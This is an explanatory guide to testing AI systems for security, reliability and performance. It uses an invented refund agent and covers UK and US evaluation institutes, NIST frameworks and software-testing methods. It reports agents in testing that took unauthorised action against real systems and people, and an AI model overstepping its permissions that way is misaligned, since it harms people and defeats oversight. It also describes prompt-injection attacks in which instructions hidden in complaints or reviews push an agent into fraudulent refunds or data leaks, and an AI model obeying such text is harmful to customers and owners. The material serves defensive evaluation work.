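# How to organise the testing of AI systems for security, reliability and performance

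## What an evaluation body does, and why security testing came first

An AI evaluation body is a public or private organisation that tests AI systems and reports the results to someone other than the developer's own team, such as a minister, a company deciding whether to buy, or the public. The British government runs one, the AI Security Institute. The United States runs another inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. The American body has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

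Both have put most of their effort into security and catastrophic misuse. Their staff want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and whether an attacker could turn an AI system against its owner. A shop or a hospital that uses AI also needs to know whether the system works, and whether it will still work next month or on a very busy day. Public testing has produced much less evidence about these questions.

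### One test from start to finish

Our example is an invented online shop whose customer-service agent looks up orders and issues refunds. All the figures that follow are also invented.

The tester starts with a question narrow enough to answer, such as "Does the agent refund purchases inside the shop's 30-day return window and refuse those outside it?" rather than "Is the agent any good?" The tester then specifies the version being tested: the exact model, the written instructions, the returns policy the agent reads, the tools it can use and any filters on its output. If the shop later rewrites the instructions, the result applies only to the old version.

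The tester then writes 200 customer conversations as test cases and adds a matching order for each to a copy of the shop's database, so that no real money moves. The shop owes the customer a refund in half of the cases.

The grader then marks the answers. A short program can check the refund itself by looking in the database after each conversation for a refund of the right amount. Judging whether the agent explained the policy correctly is harder, and takes a person or a second model working from a marking guide. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a similar arrangement for open-ended questions, in which experts in the subject write the guide, a language model applies it, and staff calibrate the automatic marks against marks from human experts.

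Suppose the agent grants 98 of the 100 refunds owed and refuses 94 of the 100 not owed. The tester should report both scores rather than average them into 96%, because the two kinds of mistake affect the shop differently. The agent annoys two customers by wrongly refusing them, and gives six others money they aren't owed. If 5,000 people a month ask for a late refund of £40 on average, a 6% error rate comes to 300 wrong refunds, or £12,000. The report should also give the version tested, the cases and the marking method. It should state the uncertainty too, because with six errors in 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12%.

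The last step is to decide whether to launch. The shop had decided beforehand to accept no more than two wrong refunds in 100, so it either delays the launch or launches with a person approving every refund on an older order, and tests again after a fix. It matters that the limit is set before anyone sees the score, because someone who has already announced a launch date may find almost any score acceptable. The UK institute wants to do the same for dangerous capabilities, by tying each threshold to a set of tests and defining in advance which results count as crossing it.

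The shop tested a system, which is different from a model. The model is the trained network, which the shop probably rents from a large developer. The system is the product built on it, with its instructions, data, tools and filters. The same model can do well in one shop and badly in another where someone wrote the returns policy carelessly. Systems also change after release, and the UK institute lists changes that could justify a new test: a new tool such as web search, extra training for a specialised field, or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

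The refund test measured performance, which is how well a system does its task, and at what speed, load and cost. Reliability is how consistently the system does what it should across repeated tries and varied conditions. To measure it, the tester would run the same conversation twenty times, or reword it, and count how often the agent decided correctly. Security is how well the system resists people who try to make it break its rules or expose data. To test it, the tester might pose as a customer and paste a paragraph into the complaint form ordering the agent to refund everything. Good results on one don't guarantee good results on another, since an agent that refused every refund would be very hard to cheat but useless.

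### Who tests, and what a result is worth

In first-party testing, a developer tests its own product. In second-party testing, a buyer tests a product before buying it. In third-party evaluation, the tester is an organisation that neither built the system nor is buying it. The labels depend on what is being tested, so our shop is a second party when it tries out a developer's model and a first party when it tests the refund agent it built on that model.

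The AI Security Institute gives several reasons for third-party testing. Third parties can choose what to test and check a company's claims without the company's conflict of interest. They can also find weaknesses that the developer missed and report them. Having more teams work on measurement should improve the methods, and governments get some warning of developments in AI.

Testing is easily confused with auditing, certification and accreditation. A tester runs the system and records what happens. An auditor checks records and practices against stated criteria, for instance to see whether a developer ran the tests it had promised. A certifier formally states that a product, process or person meets a standard. An accreditation body formally states that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do a defined kind of work. For example, a laboratory might test the refund agent and a certifier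 might issue a certificate based on the results, while an accreditation body vouches for the competence of both.

Public AI evaluation is mostly still at the first of these stages. The UK institute judged the science of evaluation "too nascent" for its results to serve as certification, and offered them as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses. Readers should expect no more than that from any such report.

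An evaluation body often has no say in the final decision either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Almost every evaluation body it found lacked the power to act on its own findings. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

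### How the public institutes came to concentrate on security

The UK institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, has been building its testing team since November 2023. In an account of its early work, it named four priorities. One was misuse, above all in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks. Another was AI's effect on people and society, including whether models can manipulate beliefs and whether their advice is safe. For the other two, the institute tested whether AI agents could act on their own in ways that limit human oversight, and how well developers' safeguards held up against attack.

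The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Weapons and hacking were among its priorities before then, so the renaming can't have started its focus on security.

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which joined its British counterpart in testing a model before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the change as a new name for the same core mission.

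The third name, CAISSI, originated in an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Reuters was using the new name by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), so the change happened within those two weeks.

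The centre's description of its role barely changed. In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* the opening sentence is the one from 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI". The mandate beneath it has six parts:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving security, and help industry to write voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
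- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, and the state of international competition;
- look for backdoors, other weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate testing with other departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad, in particular against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome.

None of the six concerns whether a product works dependably for the people who use it.

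The centre's testing depends on memoranda with leading AI companies, whose terms NIST (2026) set out in a briefing on 27 March. The centre's staff get privileged access to models before and after release, and share their results with the developer in confidence. The companies also waive their terms of service, so that testers can try to jailbreak a model (get it to bypass its safeguards) without breaking a contract. The centre also chairs a taskforce on national-security risks, whose members include the National Security Agency and the departments responsible for defence, energy and homeland security.

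On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts had 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026). By 3 August officials had finished the testing framework that the order called for. The framework is voluntary and covers the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House had not released the document, the metrics or a date on which companies would start to use it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*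 (Wang, 2026). Reuters reported that the American centre has a role in the framework.

The centre is small for the work it has to do. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has had no permanent head since July 2026, when its director resigned after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. ABC News also reported that Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its research, though "stopped" seems a little too strong. NIST's list of the centre's notices includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, and later guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. In November, NIST released a draft for public comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift"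 means the extra help that a person gets from a model. This guidance covers how to test, however, and does not report results on American models.

### Should security come first?

The simplest argument for testing security first is severity. The AI Security Institute chose its areas by their potential for harm, and a refund agent ranks very low on that measure. A shop can absorb or reverse a wrong refund, but nobody can reverse an epidemic. The worry became less hypothetical in July 2026, when the institute and two developers disclosed that agents under test had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

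Governments also know things that private testers don't. Judging whether a model's chemistry answers are dangerous requires knowing which steps real attackers get stuck on, and that information is often highly sensitive. Very few organisations can consult a weapons specialist with the right clearance, whereas any competent retailer can write test cases about refunds.

There are also few people to do the work, so the UK institute sorts its tests into tiers. Quick automated tests take one to two weeks, including the report, and only a worrying result leads to slower work by hand. The deepest tier, with full expert attack and sometimes trials with human volunteers, can take several weeks. With 30 days of access before release, one thorough assessment could use up most of the time. The institute also tried to avoid areas where it would duplicate others' work.

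That last reason is weaker, because it holds only if somebody else does the rest of the testing. Keller, Steed and Bergman, staff at the American centre, wrote in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many AI evaluations lack a precise statement of what was measured, and that evaluators often neglect testing after release. ABC News drew a comparison with cars, for which the American road-safety agency runs crash tests, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Someone choosing a refund agent has no comparable data or standards to consult, and must rely largely on the seller's figures or their own tests.

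The shop mostly can't reuse the security results, because security testers look for the most a model can do in determined hands, while the shop needs to know how reliably it does routine work. The UK institute's staff try different prompts, add training, supply tools and break safeguards to get closer to that maximum. The two purposes need separate measures, since a success rate of one in ten is alarming when the task is breaking into a network but makes an agent worthless for handling refunds. In expert red teaming, where specialists probe a model by hand, the institute usually ran each scenario only once, which can't show how consistent a system is. How to separate best-case or worst-case performance from average reliability is one of the field's open questions, according to Keller and colleagues.

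Some of the security work is directly relevant to the shop. The American centre built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files and measured how easily an attacker could hijack an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. A refund agent faces this risk because it reads strangers' messages all day. But detailed results under the developers' agreements are confidential, and the White House has not published its metrics. Part of what ordinary users lack is therefore published results, which more testing alone wouldn't provide.

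On balance, the argument for putting security first seems right about where a government should send its few security-cleared specialists. It is a much less convincing reason for public bodies to ignore the other questions, and NIST as a whole hasn't ignored them. Its Information Technology Laboratory, a separate unit from CAISSI, runs a programme that evaluates generative AI across text, images, video and code. Another programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, gives organisations resources for evaluating their own systems and deciding whether to deploy them. The laboratory is also preparing a benchmark for deepfake detection tools that is good enough for use in court, and has outlined a draft standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV, the government's collective name for checking a system).

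NIST's March briefing shows that even the security centre has done some of this wider work. The centre runs automated tests of software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics, and has issued guidance on automated evaluation, the statistics of test results and monitoring after release. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, it will support evaluation at the point of purchase. NIST was also then designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity to raise productivity and inform standards, and planning discussions with people in healthcare, finance and education about what stops them from adopting AI.

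Most of this gives an organisation better methods for testing but leaves it to run the tests itself. The closest thing to a public assessment of ordinary performance is a platform NIST opened in July 2026, which grades models in selected areas using data NIST does not publish (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Because the platform grades models, the shop would still have to test its own agent.

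## Deciding what to test across security, reliability and performance

An evaluation body usually starts from a remit too broad to test, such as "make sure that AI in online retail is safe and works". To turn the remit into a plan, the body has to list what a system should do and under what conditions, then choose a test for each item. The plan will therefore miss any failure that nobody thought to list.

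The wording of each item also affects whether it can be tested. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a US Department of Defense guidebook on testing during development, advises checking that a requirement is testable in principle and that someone could build a workable test programme around it. "The agent never reveals another customer's order" is not testable in principle, because no number of tests can establish "never". A team could test "the agent reveals no other customer's order in 1,000 attempts" within days, though even if the agent passed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

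NIST's playbook for managing AI risk also advises organisations to write down a system's task, purpose and minimum functionality, and to ask whether something other than AI would be more trustworthy.

### What the refund agent does

The online shop from the earlier example sells household goods, and its agent chats with customers who have signed in. All figures for the shop are invented. The agent's refund tool has a limit of £150, and staff handle larger refunds.

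The agent has 40,000 conversations a month. About 10,000 are with customers who are entitled to a refund, and 5,000 with customers who ask for one too late. In the first week of January, up to 600 people write to it at once.

The playbook's question about alternatives is useful here. An ordinary program can compare two dates perfectly, so the shop could build the 30-day limit into the refund tool instead of leaving that decision to the agent, and there would be less to test. But suppose the returns policy has many exceptions, for faulty goods, gifts and late deliveries, and the shop has left the whole decision to the agent.

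### The ten cells of the AI Reliability Map

MLCommons, an engineering consortium with members from industry, universities and government, has drawn up a checklist called the AI Reliability Map. Its rows list five kinds of rule, and its columns list two circumstances in which a system should keep to them. The "correctness" column covers normal use, when the system is following ordinary instructions, and the "security" column covers attacks, when someone is trying to make the system break the rule.

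MLCommons uses "reliability" for the whole map, so in its usage the word covers security as well as normal use.

The table gives one invented failure of the refund agent for each cell.

| Kind of rule | Failure in normal use | Failure under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Refuses a refund on day 29 | Refunds a stranger who claims to be the shop's manager |
| Data protection | Gives out a neighbour's phone number to help a customer find a parcel | Lists other people's orders after reading an instruction hidden in a complaint |
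| Product safety | Tells a customer to keep using a recalled charger until the new one arrives | Explains how to disable a heater's safety switch when the customer calls it a story |
| Frontier safety | Gives dangerous detail in reply to an innocent question about cleaning products | Writes malicious code that the customer has disguised as an order query |
| Psychosocial limits | Makes a grieving customer feel guilty about returning a gift | Frightens customers into paying a fake fee, after someone plants text in a product review |

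Some of the rows are broader than their names suggest. Functionality includes legal requirements as well as the deployer's own instructions, and the law takes precedence. Data protection covers personal privacy and the proper use of company data and intellectual property. Frontier safety covers offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

MLCommons argues that any moderately advanced agent that people can talk to could in theory fail in every row, whatever its purpose. Its example is a personal-finance system, which could give bad financial advice but could also design a virus on request. This seems to justify listing all ten cells, and asking even a refund agent about weapons, but not spending equally on each cell.

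Existing tests cover the map unevenly. MLCommons marks all ten cells "testing needed" and shades the areas covered by most public capability tests and by its own AILuminate safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Capability tests, such as exams in mathematics or coding, fit best under functionality in normal use. The AILuminate benchmarks seem to belong mainly under product safety, with the jailbreak benchmark in the attack column. Government institutes have done a good deal of frontier safety testing in both columns. The UK institute's work on manipulation also covers some of the psychosocial row, and the American centre's hijacking tests cover some of functionality under attack.

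Data protection seems to have the fewest tests, at least for a system that holds real customers' records. Psychosocial limits under attack seem nearly as neglected. Functionality in normal use is also less well covered than it appears, because a public benchmark can't test whether a system knows a particular shop's returns policy.

### Why security needs the other rows

MLCommons holds that a security team cannot test its column alone, because an attack is always an attempt to break some rule, and a system's resistance may vary greatly with the rule. Suppose the refund agent resists all of 100 attempts to get weapons advice but only 60 of 100 attempts to get an undeserved refund. The average of 80% would hide the 60% on refunds, which is the result that matters most to the shop.

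The security testers need the list of functionality rules before they can start. For the refund agent, this includes the returns policy with all its exceptions, because an attacker will probably target the exceptions.

Normal use can also lead to rule-breaking that people usually associate with attackers. MLCommons points out that an ordinary request might lead a system to break a privacy rule if that would get the user a "better" outcome. The neighbour's phone number in the table is a failure of this kind, since the agent was trying to help and nobody had attacked it. A team that tested data protection only with attacks would miss it.

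### Adding speed, load and cost

The MLCommons map covers how a system responds and acts before release. MLCommons leaves hardware and conventional software to existing methods, and treats development and post-release monitoring as separate stages. The map therefore has no rows for speed, load or cost, and a plan covering security, reliability and performance has to add them.

They belong in the same plan because they affect behaviour. If 600 people write at once and the order lookup times out, the agent might apologise and ask the customer to wait, or it might guess. A guess would be a functionality failure, but a tester who tried one conversation at a time would miss it.

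Whether a system is good enough also depends on its cost. MLCommons asks how many customer-service mistakes are acceptable if the system makes each interaction cheaper. Answering that requires measuring both the mistakes and the cost per interaction.

### From a list to a plan: the TEVV-Athlon draft

The map shows where failures can occur, but not which tests to run first or what to do with the results. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released on 7 August as a draft for comment, sets out a procedure for deciding both. It includes a constructed example and practical guidance, and is meant for many kinds of AI, from statistical models to agents.

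In NIST's terms, an assessment tests a system through Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks. *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework*, a notice from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describes Blocks as "targeted measurement domains". For the refund agent, an Event might be an afternoon in which ten testers try to cheat it. A Tool might be the program that searches the database for wrong refunds, and a Block might be resistance to fraud. Several Events can feed one Block, so the body can check fraud resistance with both scripted attacks and live testers.

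The procedure has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, sets out. Applied to the shop, they might go like this:

1. Articulate and organise. The shop states the decision it faces, which is whether the agent may issue refunds without a person's approval from December, and arranges the evaluation around it.
2. Define and construct. The shop and the evaluation body choose what to measure, write the cases and build the copy of the database.
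3. Apply and measure. They run the tests and collect the data.
4. Synthesise and interrogate. They work out what the results mean for the December decision, including what the tests couldn't show.

The order of the stages is useful because many organisations would otherwise start at the second, with a benchmark that somebody already has, and then look for a decision it might inform.

*NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute, describes the framework as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations. The framework has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk consultant, thinks this flexibility is a strength. In Marks's experience of technology risk assessments, organisations can become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk.

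The draft includes a warning about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. If the shop rewarded its engineers for the score on 200 known conversations, they could tune the agent to those 200 and learn little about how it would handle the next 40,000. Marks reports that NIST's answer is to combine several evaluation methods and include testing in real conditions. Marks would also ask four questions about any result: what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose these measurements, what assumptions or limits affected the results, and what they left untested.

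However, Marks says little about one drawback of flexibility. Two companies selling refund agents could each design an honest evaluation, but buyers could not compare the results. An evaluation body that assesses many similar systems probably needs a fixed core of Events for all of them and extra ones for each customer. In a comment period that closed on 6 October, NIST asked about the framework's flexibility and scope, and about kinds of testing that it doesn't handle well.

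A flexible framework also makes it easier to leave out inconvenient tests. The industry group TechNet (2025) raised a similar concern about NIST's earlier, separate outline for a testing standard. NIST had put adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, in an appendix of methods. TechNet wanted it in the main text as a core step for high-risk systems. A security team could just as easily leave out tests of refund accuracy or behaviour under load.

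Recording the choices is an easy safeguard. NIST's playbook advises organisations to document how they selected their metrics, including the ones they considered but didn't use. A reader can then see that the shop considered measuring wrongly refused refunds but decided not to, and can ask why.

### A plan for the refund agent

The plan below covers the ten cells, plus consistency, speed, load and cost. All the limits are invented, and the shop sets them before testing starts.

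| Property | Requirement | Test | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: functionality | Grants at least 97 of 100 refunds due; grants no more than 2 of 100 not due | 200 scripted conversations on a copy of the database | Shop |
| Reliability: consistency | Makes the right decision in at least 19 of 20 tries at the same case | 50 cases, with 20 reworded versions of each | Evaluation body |
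| Security: functionality | No more than 2 of 100 attacks obtain a refund | False identities, hidden instructions and invented exceptions | Evaluation body |
| Performance and security: data protection | Reveals no other customer's data in 1,000 attempts | 500 ordinary requests and 500 attacks, using invented customers | Evaluation body |
| Performance and security: product safety | Gives no dangerous advice and passes every report of injury to staff | 100 complaints about faulty goods, half of them from testers who want dangerous advice | Shop writes the cases; evaluation body marks them |
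| Performance and security: psychosocial limits | Never pressures a customer to drop a valid claim | Reviewers read 200 conversations, including some with planted text | Evaluation body |
| Performance and security: frontier safety | Refuses dangerous requests as often as the model does alone | Existing results for the model, plus 50 requests to the whole agent | Developer and public institute; evaluation body for the 50 |
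| Performance: speed and load | Answers 95 of 100 messages within five seconds, with 600 customers at once | Simulated January rush | Shop's engineers |
| Performance: cost | Costs no more than 30p per settled request, including staff time | Bills and timesheets from a two-week trial | Shop; evaluation body checks the sums |

The shop doesn't pay anyone to repeat the weapons tests. Their results depend largely on the model, and the developer and public institutes have staff better qualified to run the tests. The shop uses the 50 extra requests only to check that its own instructions haven't weakened the model's refusals.

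The test cases should resemble those the agent will handle in use. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 calls for measuring accuracy on clearly defined, realistic test sets that represent expected use, and suggests reporting results separately for different segments of the data. The shop might report results separately for customers who write in a second language, since an overall score of 97% could hide a much lower score for a small group.

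To decide which attacks to test, the testers could use a draft classification that NIST (2026) released on 9 November. It groups attacks on AI systems, particularly agents, by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The categories may change, because comments are open until 18 December, but a team could already use them to check whether all 100 of its attacks are variations on one technique.

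### When improving one property damages another

Suppose 30 of 100 attacks in the first security test succeed in getting a refund. The shop adds a filter, which is a second model that reads each conversation and blocks anything that looks like fraud. In the next test, the filter stops 98 of the 100 attacks. The agent now just meets the limit in the plan, and it would pass if the report covered only security.

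The filter also blocks 8% of legitimate refunds, or 800 honest customers a month. If the shop faces 200 attacks a month, the filter stops 196 of them, so about four in five of the people it blocks are honest customers. The plan requires the agent to grant at least 97 of 100 refunds due, but with the filter on it can grant at most 92.

The shop can also work out whether the filter saves money. If a successful attack costs £100, cutting successful attacks from 60 a month to four saves £5,600. If each of the 800 blocked customers costs £9 in staff time and lost business, the total is £7,200, so the filter loses the shop £1,600 a month. It would pay for itself only above about 257 attempted attacks a month. A tester who reports only the 98% leaves out most of what the shop needs to decide whether to use the filter.

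In a pilot for its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme, NIST (2025) addressed this problem by defining a guardrail to specify both what an application must withhold and what it may share. An application therefore violates the guardrail if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. NIST told its red teamers to try to cause both kinds of violation. For example, they could get a meal planner to put an allergen in a recipe or to withhold food advice that the user had asked for. Under this definition, each of the 800 blocked refunds would count as a failure.

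The shop could send suspicious conversations to a member of staff instead of refusing them, or use the filter only for refunds above £100. After either change, the shop would need to rerun both the fraud test and the ordinary refund test on the same version of the system.

Other trade-offs work the same way. The filter might add a second to every reply, which could break the five-second limit in January. The shop could make the agent more consistent by running the model three times on each case and taking the majority decision, but this would roughly triple what the shop pays for the model.

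### One body or several?

A country could have one evaluation body test all three properties, or let separate bodies follow a shared plan. The United States has so far mostly kept the work in separate programmes. Stanciuc reported that the White House's voluntary framework covers hacking. NIST has a separate programme for comparing AI performance, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

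The practical argument for a single body is that it avoids duplicated work. Every test in the shop's plan needs the same version of the agent, and most need the same copy of the database. Three bodies might build three copies of the database and ask the shop the same questions three times. They might also test different versions of the agent, so nobody could tell whether the filter caused the extra refusals. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, offers some official support for treating security as part of a larger whole, because it describes red teaming as a subset of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

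The need for secrecy is an argument against having a single body test security, reliability and performance. A security team has good reasons to hide the details of an attack that works, but a shop choosing between refund agents needs published results. A single body could set a different publication rule for each kind of result, but there is a risk that the security team's secrecy would spread to the other tests. The Trump administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary framework even after a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A body that withheld its speed test results in the same way would be of little use to buyers.

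Expertise is also scarce outside weapons and hacking. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) found that the tradition that aims to guarantee a minimum or average level of performance was among the least represented at recent AI venues. This kind of evaluation requires a deep understanding of how a system works, which is often lacking for general-purpose AI. This seems to favour separate specialist teams, though they could just as easily share a building.

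The hardest problem is deciding what to do when results conflict. The NIST pilot tested the same meal planner in three ways and gave it a risk score out of 10 for each, with higher scores meaning more risk. The planner scored 6.30 on a fixed set of prompts, which included requests for hamburgers suitable for someone with coeliac disease and for hot dogs "the more raw, the better". It scored 3.39 with red teamers and 2.80 with people using it as they might in ordinary life. If a separate body had run each kind of test, the three could have published quite different verdicts on the same product.

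The pattern also varied by application. Red teaming gave the worst score for a travel planner, while ordinary use gave the worst for an application meant to avoid television spoilers. This was a small pilot, with only eight prompts in the meal planner's fixed set, so the exact scores don't deserve much weight. But a body using only one method would have missed the worst result for at least one of the three applications.

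In all three cases in NIST's results, the combined score equalled the worst separate score. This rule is cautious, perhaps too cautious for a shop whose worst score came from eight unusual requests about hot dogs. Whatever rule the testers use, they should agree on it beforehand.

The best arrangement is probably separate specialist teams under one plan, with one organisation responsible for it. The teams could belong to different bodies and hold different confidential information, as long as they test the same version and report to the same place. For the refund agent, somebody has to see the 98% and the 8% together before the shop turns the filter on.

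## Testing the whole system with methods from software testing

The shop plans to run 200 scripted conversations but hasn't specified which ones. Customers can phrase a refund request in more ways than anyone could list, so the testers need a method for choosing. Software testers have worked on this problem for decades. Most of their methods are also useful for AI systems, though nearly all of them provide weaker evidence about these systems than about ordinary code.

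### Is AI testing a branch of software testing?

The US cybersecurity agency CISA argued in November 2024 that AI systems should be tested with methods from software testing, because they are a type of software. For more than forty years, engineers have used testing, evaluation, verification and validation to make software safer. An organisation that set up a separate process for AI would spend time and money relearning old lessons.

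Ordinary software has killed people too, CISA replies to the common argument that AI needs a separate testing discipline because of the harm it can do. In 1986, faults in a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 led to several deaths. Ordinary systems also have to cope with unfamiliar situations, which is another common argument for treating AI separately. Makers of automatic brakes, for example, already test for unexpected pedestrians and slippery roads.

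CISA also disputes that unpredictability is unique to AI. The Therac-25 had a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors are often hard to reproduce. In 2021, a flaw in the web server NGINX could let an attacker take total control of the machine by changing as little as one byte of input.

The British government's cross-departmental testing community disagrees. In *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, its chair, Boban (2025), argues that AI needs new testing methods because it behaves probabilistically, learns from data that may shift, and may act autonomously or opaquely.

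Two differences probably matter most to someone testing the refund agent. First, the agent has no full specification. A programmer can state what a date check should do for every pair of dates, but nobody can do the same for every message the agent might receive. Second, the agent may answer the same message differently on different runs. Unlike a race condition, which engineers can find and remove, this variation is part of how the agent normally works. Boban writes that tests can give near-certainty about each rule in a rule-based system, but usually only statistical confidence about a learned system.

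CISA would reply that certainty is rare in ordinary software too. It cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program. An engineer can still prove that a particular program, such as the date check, is correct, but nobody yet knows how to do this for the refund agent.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because CISA's claim is about strategy and organisation, and CISA accepts that the techniques need some adaptation. The shop can therefore keep its test team, list of known bugs and release process while changing how the team chooses test cases and interprets the results.

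### From single parts to the whole product

A unit test checks one small piece of code on its own. The refund tool is ordinary code, so the shop can call it directly with £150.00, which it should pay, and £150.01, which it should reject. (These figures are again invented.) The model has no pieces that can be tested alone, such as one that handles gifts, so the tester has to treat it as one very large unit.

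Integration tests check that the parts work together. Suppose the database stores a purchase date as 03/12/2026, meaning 3 December, and the model reads it as 12 March. The database and the model each pass their own tests, yet the agent refuses to refund a week-old purchase. Integration tests are good at catching such mismatches, but less good at catching cases where the model sends the tool a well-formed but wrong request, such as one with the number of the customer's other order.

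A system test, such as the 200 conversations, runs the complete product from the customer's message to the final outcome. It can show that the agent failed without showing where, so *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a procedure from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, recommends testing components separately and reading the logs when a system does badly. If the agent leaks a stranger's address, the shop needs to know whether the leak happened when the agent used a tool or when it wrote the reply, because each requires a different fix.

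In an acceptance test, the people who will use or own the product decide whether it meets their needs. Boban places this test just before release, together with an ethical review, and suggests recording how many users finish their task and what confuses them. Users may notice problems that no engineer thought of. But a fluent wrong answer can please a customer, so the shop can't rely on satisfaction scores to check whether the refunds were right.

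### Choosing the cases

Testers usually start by sorting inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, and then try one or two examples from each. For the refund agent, the classes might be ordinary returns, faulty goods, gifts and late deliveries. One example per class is often enough for ordinary code, because inputs in the same class tend to follow the same path through the program. But a model may respond differently to requests in the same class. It may handle "I'd like a refund for this kettle" correctly and fail on "the kettle's going back", so the tester needs several examples from each class.

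Boundary values are the inputs on either side of a limit, where programmers often make mistakes such as writing "less than" instead of "at most". Boban describes a benefit for people with an income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000. The tester tries people who meet both conditions, only one, or neither, and someone who earns exactly £20,000. The shop would test days 30 and 31. But many of the agent's boundaries depend on meaning, such as when a scratched pan counts as faulty, and these have no neighbouring values to try. A model can also go wrong far from any boundary, so a correct answer on day 30 is little evidence that it will answer correctly on day 12.

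Some failures occur only when two conditions are present at once. Suppose the shop wants to test four reasons for a return, three ages of purchase (recent, near the limit and too old), two price bands, two levels of English and two moods (calm and angry). Testing every combination would take 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 cases. Combinatorial testing reduces this to 12 by covering every pair of values at least once. Twelve is the minimum because there are 12 pairs of reason and age, and each case can cover only one of them.

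The 12 cases might miss a failure that appears only when an angry customer with poor English returns a gift. They also cover only the factors that somebody thought to list. Any claim about coverage has the same weakness. For a rule-based system, Boban measures the share of rules that the tests have run at least once. For a learned system, the nearest equivalent is the share of listed scenarios that the tests have run, so a team that lists only a few scenarios can easily reach 100%.

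### Changing the system, or the input

A regression suite is a set of saved tests that engineers rerun after every change to check whether something that worked has stopped working. If the agent once invented a "loyalty exception" to the 30-day limit, that conversation belongs in the suite permanently. When ordinary code fails a test it passed yesterday, something has nearly always changed, but an AI system may fail by chance, so the engineer has to repeat the test before looking for a cause.

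Metamorphic tests change an input and check that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Boban's example is an image classifier whose answer should not change much when the picture becomes 5% brighter. For the refund agent, changing the customer's name should not affect the decision. Changing the purchase date from 20 days ago to 40 days ago should turn an ordinary refund into a refusal. If the customer returns two £40 kettles instead of one, the refund should double.

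This method is useful because the tester only needs to know how the two answers should relate, not the right answer to the original case. But an agent can be consistently wrong and still pass. For example, an agent that refuses every gift will pass the test with the changed name.

Fuzzing means sending a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. It is good at finding flaws like the one in NGINX, where a tiny change in the input had drastic results. The shop can fuzz the agent with cut-off messages, thousands of repeated characters or a mixture of alphabets. A model rarely crashes on nonsense and is more likely to give a polite, plausible reply, possibly with a refund. The tester therefore has to define what counts as a failure, such as any refund without a valid order number, and have a program check for it.

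### When nobody has the right answer

An oracle is a source of the correct result for a test. A calculator, for example, is an oracle for a sum. The oracle problem is that testers often have no certain right answer to compare the system's output with.

Where the returns policy is clear, the shop's database is a good oracle for refunds. But the policy may not cover a gift that also arrived late, and two members of staff might decide such a case differently. When the agent explains a decision, many different replies could be acceptable.

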